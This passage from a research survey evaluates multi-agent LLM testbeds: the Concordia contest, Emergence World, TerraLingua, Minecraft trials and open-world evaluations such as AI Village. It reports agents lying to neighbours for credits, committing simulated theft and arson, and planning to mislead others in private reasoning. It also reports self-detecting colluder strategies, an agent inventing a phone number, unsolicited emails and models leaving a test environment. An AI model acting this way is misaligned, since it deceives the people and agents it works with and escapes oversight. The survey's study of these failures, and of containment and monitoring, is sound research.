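4. How does the event change the quantities that the experimenter tracks, such as money or votes?

The answer to the second question is a short sentence called an event statement. In symbols,

e ~ p(· | z, a)

where a is the attempted action, z is the game master's current description of the world, p is the language model and e is the event. The sign ~ means that the model draws the event at random from the continuations it considers likely. The same action in the same situation can therefore turn out differently in another run, even without a rule that calls for chance.

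Experimenters can restrict this freedom. If they track money, for instance, the game master can reject a payment larger than the agent's balance and tell the agent that its action was invalid. Concordia mixes ordinary program code with calls to the language model. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) explains that designers can let the game master improvise, hold it to coded rules, or choose anything in between.

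The agents work in a similar way. Each has a long-term memory made of text, and its scaffold selects what is relevant before prompting the model for an action. The 2023 design has the agent consider what kind of situation it is in, what kind of person it is, and what such a person would do. The agent doesn't need a payoff to maximise, because Concordia was first built to simulate people. Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues accept that one scenario can't serve equally well for simulating people and comparing agents, let alone also produce a good story. A game master that bent the rules to improve the plot, for example, would make the comparison unfair.

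### A haggling scene from prompt to score

In one of the contest's environments, two to four fruit merchants bargain over several rounds in a town called Fruitville. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reproduces parts of a scene in which Maeve Parsnipvale tries to sell bruised apples to Linnea. A contest entry called "bossy" plays Maeve.

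Before the scene starts, the program gives Maeve a life history, with memories, personality traits and a place in society, which the team behind the entry couldn't see in advance. The scaffold then turns Maeve's memories and latest observations into a prompt, and the model writes what Maeve does. She admits the apples are bruised but suggests they would make a delicious pie. She says she paid two coins for each and asks for one and a half. Linnea thinks one coin is enough, and Maeve comes down to one and a quarter. After each line, the game master works out what has happened and tells the other merchant. The scene continues until the two agree or run out of rounds.

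A reward model, also based on a language model, turns the outcome into a number. Suppose that Linnea can resell each apple for 3 coins and that Maeve has no other use for them. At a price of 1.25, Maeve gains 1.25 coins per apple and Linnea gains 1.75. Without a sale, both gain nothing. Smith and colleagues rescale each raw score using the lowest and highest scores possible in that scenario:

score = (raw − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

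If the most Maeve could gain is all 3 coins, her score is 1.25/3, or about 0.42.

An equal split would score only 0.5 on this scale. A higher price would raise Maeve's score and lower Linnea's without changing the 3 coins they gain together, so an agent can score higher by bargaining hard as well as by reaching a deal. Smith and colleagues treat individual returns as a measure of cooperation because they designed the environments so that agents do well only by finding mutual gains. This is a good reason to use returns to judge whether agents cooperate by trading, but a weaker reason to use them to judge the price they agree on.

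Reading the transcript doesn't settle the matter either. In another scene, Ivy Mossheart offers Rosalind "three coins and seven pence" for some fruit and stays polite, but fails to get a deal. A language model's summary of the scene still described Ivy as having strong interpersonal skills and cooperative intent.

### Residents, visitors and unseen scenarios

The method for testing these agents comes from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent games for reinforcement learning that several of the contest's organisers helped build. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) separates the substrate (the map, the objects and the rules of physics) from the background population of other agents. Together, the two make a scenario. The agents being tested may train in the substrate but meet the background population only in the test, so they can't succeed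 by memorising the habits of particular partners.

In Concordia, the substrate is a social situation run by the game master. Smith and colleagues write it as

E = ⟨S, O, A, p⟩

This is close to the general description of a multi-agent environment in the first section, but it has no rewards, and scoring is a separate step. S, O and A are again the states, observations and actions, and p gives the probability of each next state and of what each agent observes.

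*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) mixes the populations in two ways. In resident mode, the focal agents (those under test) outnumber the background agents, and in visitor mode they are the minority. For example, five workers might be deciding whether to strike. In resident mode, four might be copies of the focal agent and the fifth a background agent who keeps working for the day's wage. This tests whether the four can sustain their strike despite the defector. In visitor mode, a single copy of the focal agent joins four background agents and has to recognise and fit in with their established way of organising. An agent that cooperates only with its own copies should do well as a resident and poorly as a visitor.

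Some contestants tried to exploit the difference. A team called Secret AIgent designed its agent to detect copies of itself so that they could cooperate, and an entry called Sherlock looked for possible colluders and changed its strategy if it found any. They finished 20th and 23rd in the first stage, behind one of the organisers' own simple agents.

The contest followed Melting Pot in keeping some scenarios secret. From September to November 2024, teams could submit an agent once a day and see its score on public scenarios. The organisers then tested the final entries on 14 held-out scenarios with new times, places, numbers of players and partners. But the five underlying environments stayed the same, so every team knew its agent might have to haggle or go on strike. The held-out scenarios therefore test how agents handle new settings and partners, but not kinds of dilemma their designers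 had never considered.

The Concordia contest differed from Melting Pot mainly in what contestants built. Melting Pot tests populations of agents produced by a training method, whereas Concordia teams wrote only the scaffold for agents that all ran on the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The organisers also limited how often an agent could call the model at each step. These rules stopped richer teams from buying an advantage, so differences between entries came from their scaffolds.

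### Five environments and 25 entries

The organisers labelled each environment beforehand with the abilities they expected it to require:

| Environment | What the agents do | Expected abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Reality Show | Talk, then play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation, following conventions |
| Pub Coordination | Try to meet friends at the same pub despite different tastes and unexpected closures | Coordination, persuasion, hidden information, social networks |
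| Haggling | Bargain over the price of fruit | Negotiation, calculation |
| Labor Collective Action | Choose between striking for higher wages and earning today's pay | Discouraging antisocial behaviour, persuasion, calculation |
| State Formation | Negotiate an alliance between two villages against raiders while keeping the villagers' support | Negotiation, persuasion |

The contest drew 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted final agents. Their average score was 0.426 out of 1, but it varied a lot between scenarios and came close to 0.9 in one of them. As the haggling example shows, even ideal partners can't all reach the maximum if it includes outcomes in which one player takes nearly everything, so an average of 0.426 doesn't mean that agents achieved 43% of the possible cooperation.

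The results are easier to interpret when compared with a baseline, the organisers' "rational agent", which was an ordinary scaffold without a contestant's special design. In a results post from March 2025, *Concordia Contest*, the Cooperative AI Foundation counted 15 entries that beat its best baseline. In the later paper, only five did significantly better than the rational agent, while most entries did about as well or significantly worse. With the same small model, most of the teams' ideas about empathy, reputation or other agents' beliefs brought no clear improvement.

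The organisers ranked the entries by Elo, a rating based on wins and losses, and ran five of them in a final cross-play round with the rational agent.

| Agent | First-stage rank | First-stage Elo | Final Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| taehun_cgcal | 4 | 1564 | 1561 |
| fluffyagent_v16 | 2 | 1577 | 1538 |
| loss_aversion_agent | 5 | 1562 | 1533 |
| super_agent | 3 | 1566 | 1476 |
| Rational agent (baseline) | 16 | 1477 | 1459 |
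| MegaMind | 1 | 1588 | 1433 |

Elo ratings are relative to the field, so only the order is comparable between the two stages. The order changed a great deal. MegaMind, which chose among several "expert" personalities to counter its opponents, went from first to last by Elo, though other ranking methods put it fourth in the final. The winner, by Taehun Cha, looked for common ground between the other agents while considering its own expected profit. One contest with six finalists can't establish that seeking common ground works better than countering opponents, but the result shows that an agent's rank against the organisers' characters is a poor guide to its rank against other strong entries.

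### Persuasion and norm enforcement

Smith and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how each labelled ability affected scores. Expected scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required any one of persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Discouraging antisocial behaviour, usually called norm enforcement, means recognising uncooperative actions and punishing them appropriately. In a second analysis, persuasion was the main ability that set the best entries apart from the rational agent, and the worst entries were typically weak at enforcing norms.

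These estimates are hard to separate from the effects of the environments. Four of the five environments have the persuasion label, so the effect of persuasion is close to the difference between haggling and everything else. Only Reality Show has the label for following conventions. If the labels were the same for every scenario in an environment, anything else that made Reality Show difficult would lower the agents' estimated ability to follow conventions. With eight labels and only 14 scenarios, the effects would be hard to separate even if the labels varied somewhat within environments.

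The second analysis kept only the labels that went with lower scores, so it could hardly have found that a label made a scenario easier. For some agents, its predictions were also worse than guessing the agent's average score.

A low persuasion score might also reflect the partners more than the persuader. The organisers deliberately gave some background characters stubborn strategies, and if a character will not change its mind, good and bad arguments earn the same score. To measure persuasion directly, researchers could pair several agents with the same partner, knowing in advance how willing that partner is to be persuaded, and compare how often each agent succeeds.

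Even a clean measurement would reflect capability more than propensity. Agents in the contest had some short-term reasons to defect, but defecting usually lowered their own returns in the end. A high score therefore shows that an agent can find ways to cooperate when cooperating is in its interest. It gives little evidence about what the agent would do if it could gain by cheating, which is what CoopEval's single-round games tested.

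### One small model and harder partners

All the results come from Gemma 2 9B, a small model from mid-2024. Smith and colleagues chose it because it performed best for its cost and kept the contest affordable. They report that it sometimes failed to produce meaningful output, and contestants often saw agents say one thing and then do another. An agent that promised to strike and then went to work may have lost track of its plan rather than betrayed the others. The scores are therefore weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which are far better at following a plan. Rerunning the contest's agents with a current model would show how much of the difficulty came from Gemma. This should be feasible because the organisers have released the environments and the agents' code.

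Several participants said that their agents did much better on the public scenarios than on the held-out ones. Smith and colleagues suggest that teams may have tuned their agents too closely to the public scenarios, and that the final scores may therefore understate what language models can do. This is plausible, since teams adjusted their designs in response to the leaderboard. But the two sets of scenarios also differed in difficulty. The background characters in the public scenarios tended to cooperate, whereas some in the held-out scenarios were deliberately uncooperative. Participants also complained that the organisers had changed the evaluation model partway through the contest. Any of these factors could have lowered the scores, and the published results don't separate their effects.

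### The game master as part of the instrument

Concordia's game master is a language model that reads what a character says and decides whether she has made an offer, accepted one or done neither, whereas ALEM uses fixed rules to determine whether an axe blow fells a tree. An agent in Concordia could score higher because the game master interprets its writing correctly, even if its strategy is no better. Smith and colleagues report results with only one model, so it is unknown how much the ranking would change under a different game master.

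Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of gdm-concordia* (2025), an archive of the library's release notes, shows that such problems are real. In September 2024, the developers changed the game master's prompt to make it equivocate less often. On 13 November, two days before the contest's development phase ended, they fixed an error in a component that calculates payoffs. The error had prevented some players from seeing the outcomes of certain steps, and a player who can't see what its partners did will seem slow to respond to them.

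More faults came to light after the contest. Google DeepMind's *Releases* (2026) describes one in which the memory discarded an agent's action as a duplicate if it exactly matched the agent's action in an earlier round. The game master could then decide the outcome from out-of-date information. Steady cooperation often means repeating an action, so this fault could have distorted the behaviour that a cooperation test measures. The notes don't link it to the contest, which used a much earlier version. The March 2026 release added an option to stop the language model from writing the agents' observations, to prevent information from leaking. In a haggling scene, for example, a game master that has access to both merchants' limits might reveal one merchant's limit to the other.

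Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues recommended in 2023 that researchers vary the wording of prompts to check that irrelevant details don't affect the outcome. Researchers could check the referee in a similar way by saving the agents' attempted actions, giving them to several game masters and counting how often the verdicts differ. If the verdicts nearly always agreed, the freedom of the setting would have made the results only slightly less reliable.

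### Later versions and contests

Newer versions of Concordia make such checks easier. Version 2.0, from July 2025, implements the game master as the same kind of object as an agent, so researchers can customise both in the same way. It can also save a simulation and restart it from that point, which would allow replays like the one Rehm used to hold repeated votes on the same law. Since February 2026, the standard setup has allowed the agents and the game master to run on different models, so researchers can change the agents' model without changing the game master's. The developers have also replaced some of the language model's decisions with simple text processing.

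Concordia's code still changes so quickly that experiments are hard to repeat exactly. When researchers at the United Nations University built a tool for running Concordia without programming, they published the exact copy of version 2.4.0 they used for their results, including two small corrections to the game master (*The Concordia Simulation Builder Is Now Open Source*, 2026). Repeating the 2024 contest would require the November 2024 version, because the developers have since deleted much of the old code.

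Later contests have moved away from Concordia. *MindGames* (2026) reports on a NeurIPS 2025 competition in which agents played several games in a live arena. The games test social reasoning, such as working out what others believe when some information is hidden. The *GLEE Competition at IAB@NeurIPS 2026* covers bargaining, negotiation and persuasion, so it overlaps more with the Concordia scenarios. Entrants run their agents live against other agents and human players. Human players are harder to standardise than a background population written by the organisers, but they allow a more direct test of whether an agent can persuade people, not only other language models.

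## Long-running agent societies and live deployments

A haggling scene in Concordia ends after a few rounds, but other testbeds keep the same agents running together for hours, days or weeks, long enough for debts, grudges, laws and written records to build up. An early example was Smallville, a simulated town that Stanford researchers built in 2023. Project Sid then put a thousand agents into the building game Minecraft. According to BBC Science Focus' *1,000 AIs were left to build their own village*, Project Sid's developers had to add mechanisms to keep the society from collapsing.

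### Emergence World

In 2026 the company Emergence AI ran five simulated towns for 15 days each, with ten agents per town. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD* reports the crime counts, and *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules, prompts and further results.

The agents have more than 120 tools and over 40 places to go. Many tools work only in one place, so an agent has to walk to the library to do research. The weather follows New York City's, and the news comes from live news services. Agents can propose laws, and a proposal that wins 70% support may change the constitution, create a new agent or remove an existing one. Each agent has a role, such as scientist or conflict mediator, but the town as a whole has no goal.

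An agent's energy falls constantly, and the agent dies when it reaches zero. Recharging costs credits. Each agent starts with three credits and can get more by winning grants that the other agents vote on, asking other agents for credits, or stealing theirs. The rules forbid theft, violence and arson, but the program lets agents commit all three and counts each successful punch, theft or arson as a crime.

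| World | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | Articles added to the constitution | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 12 | 5 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | 15 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 (all dead within about 4 days) | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 (all dead within 7 days) | 0 | 0 |

The crime totals are misleading because the worlds lasted for different lengths of time. Gemini's agents committed 683 crimes in 15 days and Grok's committed 183 in four, which is about 46 a day in both worlds. Yet all of Gemini's agents survived and all of Grok's died, so the crime rate alone can't explain why Grok's world collapsed. GPT-5-mini's agents also died, with only two recorded crimes. Emergence AI reports that they died because they didn't take the actions they needed to survive. This looks like a lack of capability, whereas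 the crime counts are supposed to measure propensities.

The prompts make those propensities hard to judge. Every agent has a need called Influence, and the prompt lists punching and intimidating others among the ways to restore it, but adds that physical violence is criminal. Some roles encourage violence further. The prompt for Anchor, the conflict mediator, describes complacency as the enemy and physical confrontations as one way to create real stakes. On the first day of the Grok world, Anchor returned a punch with the words "punch the complacency out!", which broke the law but fit its assigned role.

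The counts therefore partly measure how a model handles contradictory instructions. Claude's agents committed no crimes under the same instructions, but the results don't show that the other models' agents would turn violent without such a prompt. The version of Grok used also doesn't reason before answering, which may have affected how it handled the instructions.

Claude's world was the most law-abiding and also had the most confirmed lies. Typically, an agent with credits left told its neighbours that it had none and was about to shut down. An LLM judge flagged suspected lies, and Akkil and colleagues checked them against the program's records. But they counted each message separately, so one false plea sent to five neighbours counts as five deceptions. Claude's world also ran for the full 15 days, so its 18 deceptions come to 1.2 a day, compared with about one a day in Grok's short-lived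 world.

The mixed world is the most interesting of the five, because agents outside the laboratory will often meet agents built on other models. One of its two Claude agents, Kade, threatened another agent, Flora, and robbed it twice, after Flora had burned down Kade's home twice. The threat and robberies were Kade's only offences in 4,122 actions. Emergence AI takes them as a sign that safe agents can learn unsafe norms from their neighbours. But a Claude agent might retaliate against an arsonist whatever models its neighbours were built on, and the all-Claude world didn't test this because nobody there burned anything.

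Grok's agents changed in the other direction, committing offences in 4.6% of their actions in their own world and 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues suggest that more peaceful neighbours restrained them. But the mixed world had only three Grok agents, in three of the ten roles, and a Gemini agent was the conflict mediator. Researchers would have to rotate the models through the roles across several worlds to separate the effect of the neighbours from that of the role.

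Akkil and colleagues also note that crime in the mixed world eventually levelled off, possibly because the agents had begun to restrain themselves. A simpler explanation is that seven of the ten agents had died. The records are also inconsistent. Akkil and colleagues list 237 offences in this world, while the company's report lists 352, and they attribute 56 acts of arson to Flora in one passage and 28 in another.

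### Ten agents in one world are not ten samples

Suppose researchers measure how often each of the ten agents steals and use the average to describe the model. Ten independent agents would provide ten pieces of evidence. But agents in one town react to one another, and a single theft can set off a chain of reprisals. Let σ² be the variance of one agent's score and ρ the correlation between any two agents in the same world. The variance of the average of n agents is then

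σ²/n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The average of m independent agents has a variance of σ²/m. The two are equal when

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ten agents and a correlation of 0.5, m is 10/(1 + 9 × 0.5) = 10/5.5, or about 1.8, so the ten agents provide less evidence than two independent ones would. Adding more agents to the same world hardly helps, because m never exceeds 1/ρ, which is 2 here. Even a world of fifty agents would be worth fewer than two independent agents. Running five separate worlds of ten agents would be worth about nine.

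The value of 0.5 is only an illustration, since nobody has published the correlation for Emergence World and it can't be estimated from a single run per model. If it were 0.1, ten agents would count as about five independent agents. A town-wide outcome, such as the constitution, provides only one observation per run, however many agents vote.

Emergence AI ran each configuration several times and reports that the numbers varied but each world's general character stayed the same. Repeated runs are better evidence than a single run with any number of agents. But Emergence AI published figures from only one representative run per world, and didn't give the number of runs or the range of results, so readers can't tell how much the count of 683 crimes might vary between runs.

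Akkil and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rank the models statistically and present their observations as illustrations. News coverage was less careful, with Fortune (2026) introducing the experiment as a way to see what kind of world each AI builds and whether it lasts. Akkil and colleagues also suggest that a society's fate may be predictable from its first week. But two of their five worlds had died out by the end of that week, and a useful test would need many worlds whose outcomes were still undecided at that point.

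### TerraLingua: births, deaths and notes

*TerraLingua* (2026), by researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, uses a simpler world but a stronger experimental design. The researchers changed one or two features at a time and ran each version five times.

Each run starts with 20 agents on a 50-by-50 grid. Agents eat to gain energy and die when it runs out or when they reach 100 steps of age. They can give energy to others, take it from them, or use it to produce a child that inherits a slightly altered version of their personality. They can also write notes, called artifacts, which may outlast their authors and which later agents can read, edit or destroy. A run lasts up to 3,000 steps, or 30 full lifespans. All agents use the same fairly small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B.

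The table shows six of the eight versions. In the standard version, food is scarce, agents see one step of history, and the prompt gives them little guidance on what to aim for.

| Version | Average survival of the population (steps) | Notes written per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,671 | 5.31 |
| No guidance on aims | 1,590 | 2.33 |
| Told to be creative | 108 | 9.62 |
| 20 steps of history | 755 | 2.84 |
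| 20 steps of history and plentiful food | 419 | 3.70 |
| Notes that nobody can read | 2,251 | 3.29 |

The agents told to be creative died out quickly, and the researchers conclude from this that too much outside motivation destabilises a society. But these agents may have died out because they hardly ever reproduced. An agent takes only one action per step, and they spent their turns writing. Their populations lasted 108 steps on average, barely longer than the 100 steps one agent can live, so most of these societies probably ended when the founders died without children.

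Populations whose agents saw longer histories died out sooner. This resembles Liu and colleagues' finding that longer memory often reduced cooperation in small games. Agents with plentiful food were more aggressive than those in most other versions, which the researchers attribute to the abundance. But these agents also saw 20 steps of history, which makes the effect of food harder to judge. The right comparison is with the other long-history version, not the standard one. Populations with plentiful food still died out sooner than in that version, which suggests that the extra food didn't help.

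The version with unreadable notes is the most informative because it removes only the shared written record. Agents could still write notes, but no one could read them. They helped one another less, attacked one another more and split into more groups, yet their populations survived the longest. The researchers suggest that agents had an easier task because they had fewer texts to read. If so, shared notes supported cooperation but did not help the population survive longer.

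Some of the notes show behaviour that a fixed list of actions would have missed. One agent posted a warning that food was sparse in the south, but wrote in its private reasoning that it hoped to mislead the others and have a clear path. In another run, some agents posted notes ordering everyone to report to a command hub, and others replied with manifestos for freedom. The game's rules don't mention propaganda or manifestos, but the model had surely read many examples of both in training.

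The main claim of *TerraLingua* is that agents build on earlier notes, so their culture accumulates. A second language model, called the AI Anthropologist, traced which notes drew on which. The longest chain averaged 175 notes in the standard version and 102 with plentiful food. The researchers take the shorter chains as a sign that well-fed agents rarely built on prior work. But those populations lasted only a quarter as long, so their chains grew more than twice as fast per step of survival.

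The researchers also found that, on average, 41% of the agents in a community read a note from that community, compared with 6% of outsiders. They take this as evidence that groups developed their own shared memory. Part of the gap follows from how they defined a community. A program grouped agents by their interactions and counted exchanging a note ten times as much as sending a message, so agents who exchanged notes were likely to be placed in the same community.

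### The Minecraft trials

In October 2026, Y Combinator Labs, part of the start-up investor Y Combinator, and the company Olam Labs published a trial with a larger group and much newer models. They put 50 agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol into Minecraft for three hours and asked them to build a thriving civilisation. Ámbito's *Resultado inesperado* reports that the agents had a directory of names and a place to share documents, but no assigned leader or jobs.

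Berliner Zeitung's *50 KIs sollten eine Zivilisation gründen* reports that the agents felled almost every tree in reach within 90 seconds. Of the 49 other agents, 46 sent their first message to Ada, whose name was at the top of the directory, and Ada became the leader without an election. Monsters killed 22 agents in the first 20 minutes. Agents that died lost only their equipment and reappeared at once, but the colony became very cautious. Ada eventually told everyone to wait in lit shelters until they received a safe task.

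The agents' administration continued to grow. Four agents spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" for one piece of bone meal and one wheat plant. After an agent ate a roast chicken that Ada had thrown to someone else, the colony held an inquiry and ruled that food must go into labelled chests. The agents exchanged about 5,900 messages in all but did not build a thriving civilisation.

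The researchers compare this to coding agents that become fixated on one step or overly careful as soon as something seems risky. That may be right, but it rests on one run with one model. By the formula above, with a correlation of 0.5, the run's 50 agents are equivalent to 1.96 independent ones. The design may also have caused part of the result. Ada's rise looks like a product of the directory. The researchers have released their code, so they or other teams could test this by shuffling the names.

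Playground.ru's *Команда из четырех ИИ-агентов Gemini 4 Argon полностью прошла Minecraft* reports that in a Google experiment under different conditions, four agents running on Gemini 4 Argon killed the Ender Dragon, Minecraft's final boss, after 27 hours of play on the easy setting. They divided up the work within ten minutes and died 605 times along the way. According to 24 Канал's *ИИ-агенты Google первыми в мире получили уникальное достижение в Minecraft*, they sent only 229 messages. That is about 2 per agent per hour, compared with 39 in the colony.

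The two experiments differed in their models, running time and goals as well as team size, so they don't show that small teams get work done while large ones just talk. An agent can tell when it has killed the dragon, but "build a thriving civilisation" has no clear end point. Google's one success shows that such a team can finish the game, but a single failure shows much less, because the next run might have gone better.

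The Y Combinator and Olam researchers also set teams of GPT-6.1 Sol against teams of Claude Opus 5.5. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* reports that the GPT team won six of seven matches in Mindustry, a strategy game in which players also defend a base. If the teams were evenly matched, each of the 2⁷ = 128 possible sequences of results would be equally likely. The GPT team wins all seven matches in one of these and exactly six in seven others. The chance of six or more wins is therefore

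(7 + 1)/128 = 6.25%

If the two teams were evenly matched, the chance of a result at least as lopsided as GPT's 6–1 win would be 6.25%, provided the researchers had named GPT as the likely winner beforehand. If they would have found a 6–1 win for Claude equally noteworthy, the chance doubles to 12.5%. A 95% confidence interval for the GPT team's true winning rate runs from about 42% to nearly 100%, so the result favours GPT without ruling out an even contest. *Agent Island* ranks 49 models in a different multiplayer game from 999 games, and gives the uncertainty for each model's skill.

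Even if GPT's advantage is real, its cause is unclear. The researchers observed that the GPT agents acted like a hive, while the Claude agents had one leader and made decisions democratically, and they concluded that the hive was the better strategy. But the teams differed in both model and organisation. Testing a team of Claude agents told to work as a hive would help separate the effects of the two.

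The scaffold can also affect results. In Bed Wars, a game in which each team protects its own base and attacks the other's, a software fault stopped agents from breaking blocks. The GPT agents found the cause and shared workarounds, while several Claude agents decided that breaking blocks was impossible. The fault made the match useful for studying how agents cope with broken tools, but a poorer test of strategy.

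### Open-world evaluations

All these societies live inside a program that researchers can stop and restart. Tests with real customers and websites give up that control in return for more realistic conditions. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, place evaluations along five dimensions:

1. **Openness:** whether the agent deals with live users, services or platforms.
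2. **Complexity and duration:** whether the task would take a person days or weeks and has many steps that depend on one another.
3. **Number of tasks:** whether there are few enough tasks for researchers to study each one closely.
4. **Human intervention:** whether people may help when an agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test.
5. **Method of evaluation:** whether the conclusions come mainly from reading the agent's logs, rather than from a single score.

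No single dimension decides whether a project counts. Kapoor and colleagues include one in which Claude agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run, even though it ran in a closed environment.

They argue that benchmarks can overstate or understate what agents can do. Developers can train models on any task precise enough to score automatically, so scores may rise faster than real ability. A low score may also reflect a website that blocked the agent or a budget that was too small. With only one or two tasks, researchers can clear such obstacles and find out the most an agent can do.

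In the researchers' own first experiment, a single agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent wrote and submitted the app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People stepped in five times, but four of these interventions were due to Apple's rules, the researchers' approval step or a software crash. Only one was the agent's fault, when it lost track of login details it already had.

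The logs contained details that a pass/fail result would have hidden. When filling in Apple's form, the agent made up a phone number instead of asking the researchers for one. Kapoor and colleagues admit that they may have encouraged this by telling the agent that it would lose marks for avoidable requests for help. Without being told to, the agent also found a cheaper way to check on the review, which cut its running costs from $35 to $3 an hour. The finished app had a sound switch that did nothing.

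They had also told the agent that this was an evaluation. This does little harm in a test of capability, since publishing an app shows that the agent can do it, whether or not it knows someone is watching. For most questions about agent societies, though, it could distort the results, because an agent that knows about the test may steal or deceive less than it otherwise would.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge several limits of these evaluations. Other teams can't repeat a run exactly, and the internet an agent consults will have changed a year later. Differences between runs of the same agent may be larger than differences between agents, so the results can't be used to rank models. Judging the work requires experts, and even they may miss something in logs of hundreds of millions of tokens. When people help an agent, it is harder to tell what the agent achieved by itself.

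A single success is also weak evidence of reliability. An agent that succeeds one time in ten has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If its developers publish only a success, readers can't tell the agent from one that nearly always succeeds. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the success rate for a given budget where possible, along with every intervention and the full logs.

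### AI Village and other live groups of agents

Most open-world evaluations so far have tested agents working alone. Of the ten that Kapoor and colleagues describe in detail, only three had several agents working together. The one closest to an agent society is AI Village, which AI Digest has run since April 2025. Each agent has its own computer, and all share a group chat. The organisers set goals such as raising money for charity, holding an in-person event or finding readers for a newsletter. The project costs about $50,000 a year.

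The agents have built word games and kept projects going for weeks, and the models that joined in late 2025 did noticeably better than earlier ones. But the agents have invented facts, repeated fruitless actions and struggled with ordinary websites. These problems make it hard to study how they cooperate, since an agent that fails to deliver its part of a joint project may have been unable to click a button.

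In one week in 2025, for example, the agents had three hours a day for five days to complete as many games as they could. The scaffold showed them screenshots and let them act only every few seconds, so AI Digest advised them to avoid games that needed quick reactions. AI Digest's *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants* reports that GPT-5 spent a day and a half writing a spreadsheet and trying to share it. Grok 4 often couldn't write its commands in the format the scaffold required. It started a chess game against a very weak program but didn't finish, then briefly copied GPT-5 by trying Minesweeper.

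Grok's switch to Minesweeper is a small example of how agents in a shared chat aren't independent. If one agent picks a bad game and three others follow, all four failures have the same cause.

The agents had another week of games in June 2026, and AI Digest reports far better results. Claude Opus 4.6 won twelve different games in four days and got full marks in two classic text adventures. Claude Opus 4.8 beat the chess program Stockfish at level 4. The models had improved, but many of the 2026 games also ran as plain text in a terminal, which suits a language model much better than clicking on screenshots. Comparing the two weeks therefore can't show how much of the progress came from the models and how much from the choice of games.

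In the other two group projects, agents wrote software. *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (Ars Technica, 2026) reports that 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 spent two weeks writing a compiler in a shared codebase, at a cost of about $20,000. The compiler could compile the Linux kernel, but once the code reached around 100,000 lines, the agents' fixes began to break parts that had worked before. The project is strong evidence of what such a group can do, but it doesn't show how much the other 15 agents added, because there was no single-agent run on the same budget to compare it with.

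The company Cursor had hundreds of GPT-5.2 agents write a web browser in a week. At first all the agents had equal standing, and only two or three did effective work. After Cursor reorganised them into a hierarchy, they produced over a million lines of code and a browser that could display simple sites. Fortune (2026) judged that such swarms were not ready for business use.

A hierarchy helped Cursor's agents write a browser, while in a Mindustry battle the team without a single leader won. These results needn't conflict, since the two tasks may call for different kinds of organisation. But each comes from one project in which other things also varied, so neither is a good basis for deciding how to organise a group of agents.

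All three groups had mostly common goals. Live tests of conflicting interests have usually set an agent against people, as in Project Vend, where a Claude agent ran a small shop in Anthropic's office. Staff of the *Wall Street Journal* talked it into giving away its stock. None of the ten evaluations includes a live market in which agents from rival companies bargain with real money, which would more closely resemble the mixed-motive games in earlier sections.

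### Containment as part of the design

An agent with an email account can bother real people, unlike one that burns down a simulated library in Emergence World. Agents in AI Village once tried to send hundreds of unsolicited emails. Safe containment is one of the Cooperative AI Foundation's five requirements for a testbed, and it is easiest to provide if researchers plan for it before the agents start. Researchers also need to test the containment, because models left an OpenAI test environment in July 2026.

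Akkil and colleagues distinguish between rules in the prompt, which work only if the model obeys them, and checks in the program, which block an action whatever the model decides. Emergence World uses such checks to keep agents from voting outside the town hall, but leaves theft and arson to the agents' judgement because the researchers want to see how the agents behave. It seems sensible for other testbeds, too, to let agents misbehave towards one another inside the simulation, as long as the program controls every action that reaches the outside world.

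Tools that agents write themselves are a harder case because the designers can't check them in advance. In Emergence World, the population must approve a new tool by vote, and a separate language model must then review its code. The experiment hardly tested this safeguard, since agents in the five worlds registered only two new tools.

In a live test, some actions have to reach the outside world. Kapoor and colleagues ran their agent on an isolated virtual computer, checked on it daily and left the final decision to publish the app to a person, but they discovered the invented phone number only when they read the logs later. They now recommend using a second agent to monitor the first and raise an alarm immediately. Google's Minecraft team used a fifth agent to watch for cheating, though such a monitor is also a language model and can make mistakes.

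Groups of agents need limits beyond those on each agent. If ten agents may each send 20 emails a day, together they can send 200, possibly all to the same person. A limit on the group's total would prevent this, and so would requiring a person to approve the first message to any new recipient. Such rules also affect the results, because agents that wait hours for approval will plan differently from agents that don't, so researchers should report their containment rules along with the model and the scaffold.

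## Scoring open-ended interaction and repeating the experiment

The more freely agents can talk and act, the more a score depends on interpretation. Suppose an agent at the shared lake tells the others it will "go easy this month" and then catches 12 tons. The simulation records the catch exactly, but whether the agent broke a promise is harder to establish, because that depends on what "go easy" meant and whether the others took it as a commitment. This question doesn't arise in a payoff-matrix game, where cooperating is one of two permitted moves.

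Researchers have five main ways to score what happens:

| Method | What it might record at the lake | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome score | The fish survived the year | Whether the agents showed restraint or were just bad at fishing |
| Event count | Nine catches above the sustainable share | The reasons for them, and any event that nobody thought to count |
| Process measure | The agents agreed on a quota before most harvests | Whether the quota made any difference |
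| LLM judge | "Go easy" was a promise, and the agent broke it | Irony, context and who is quoting whom |
| Human reading | The agent misunderstood the quota | Whatever is in the logs that nobody has time to read |

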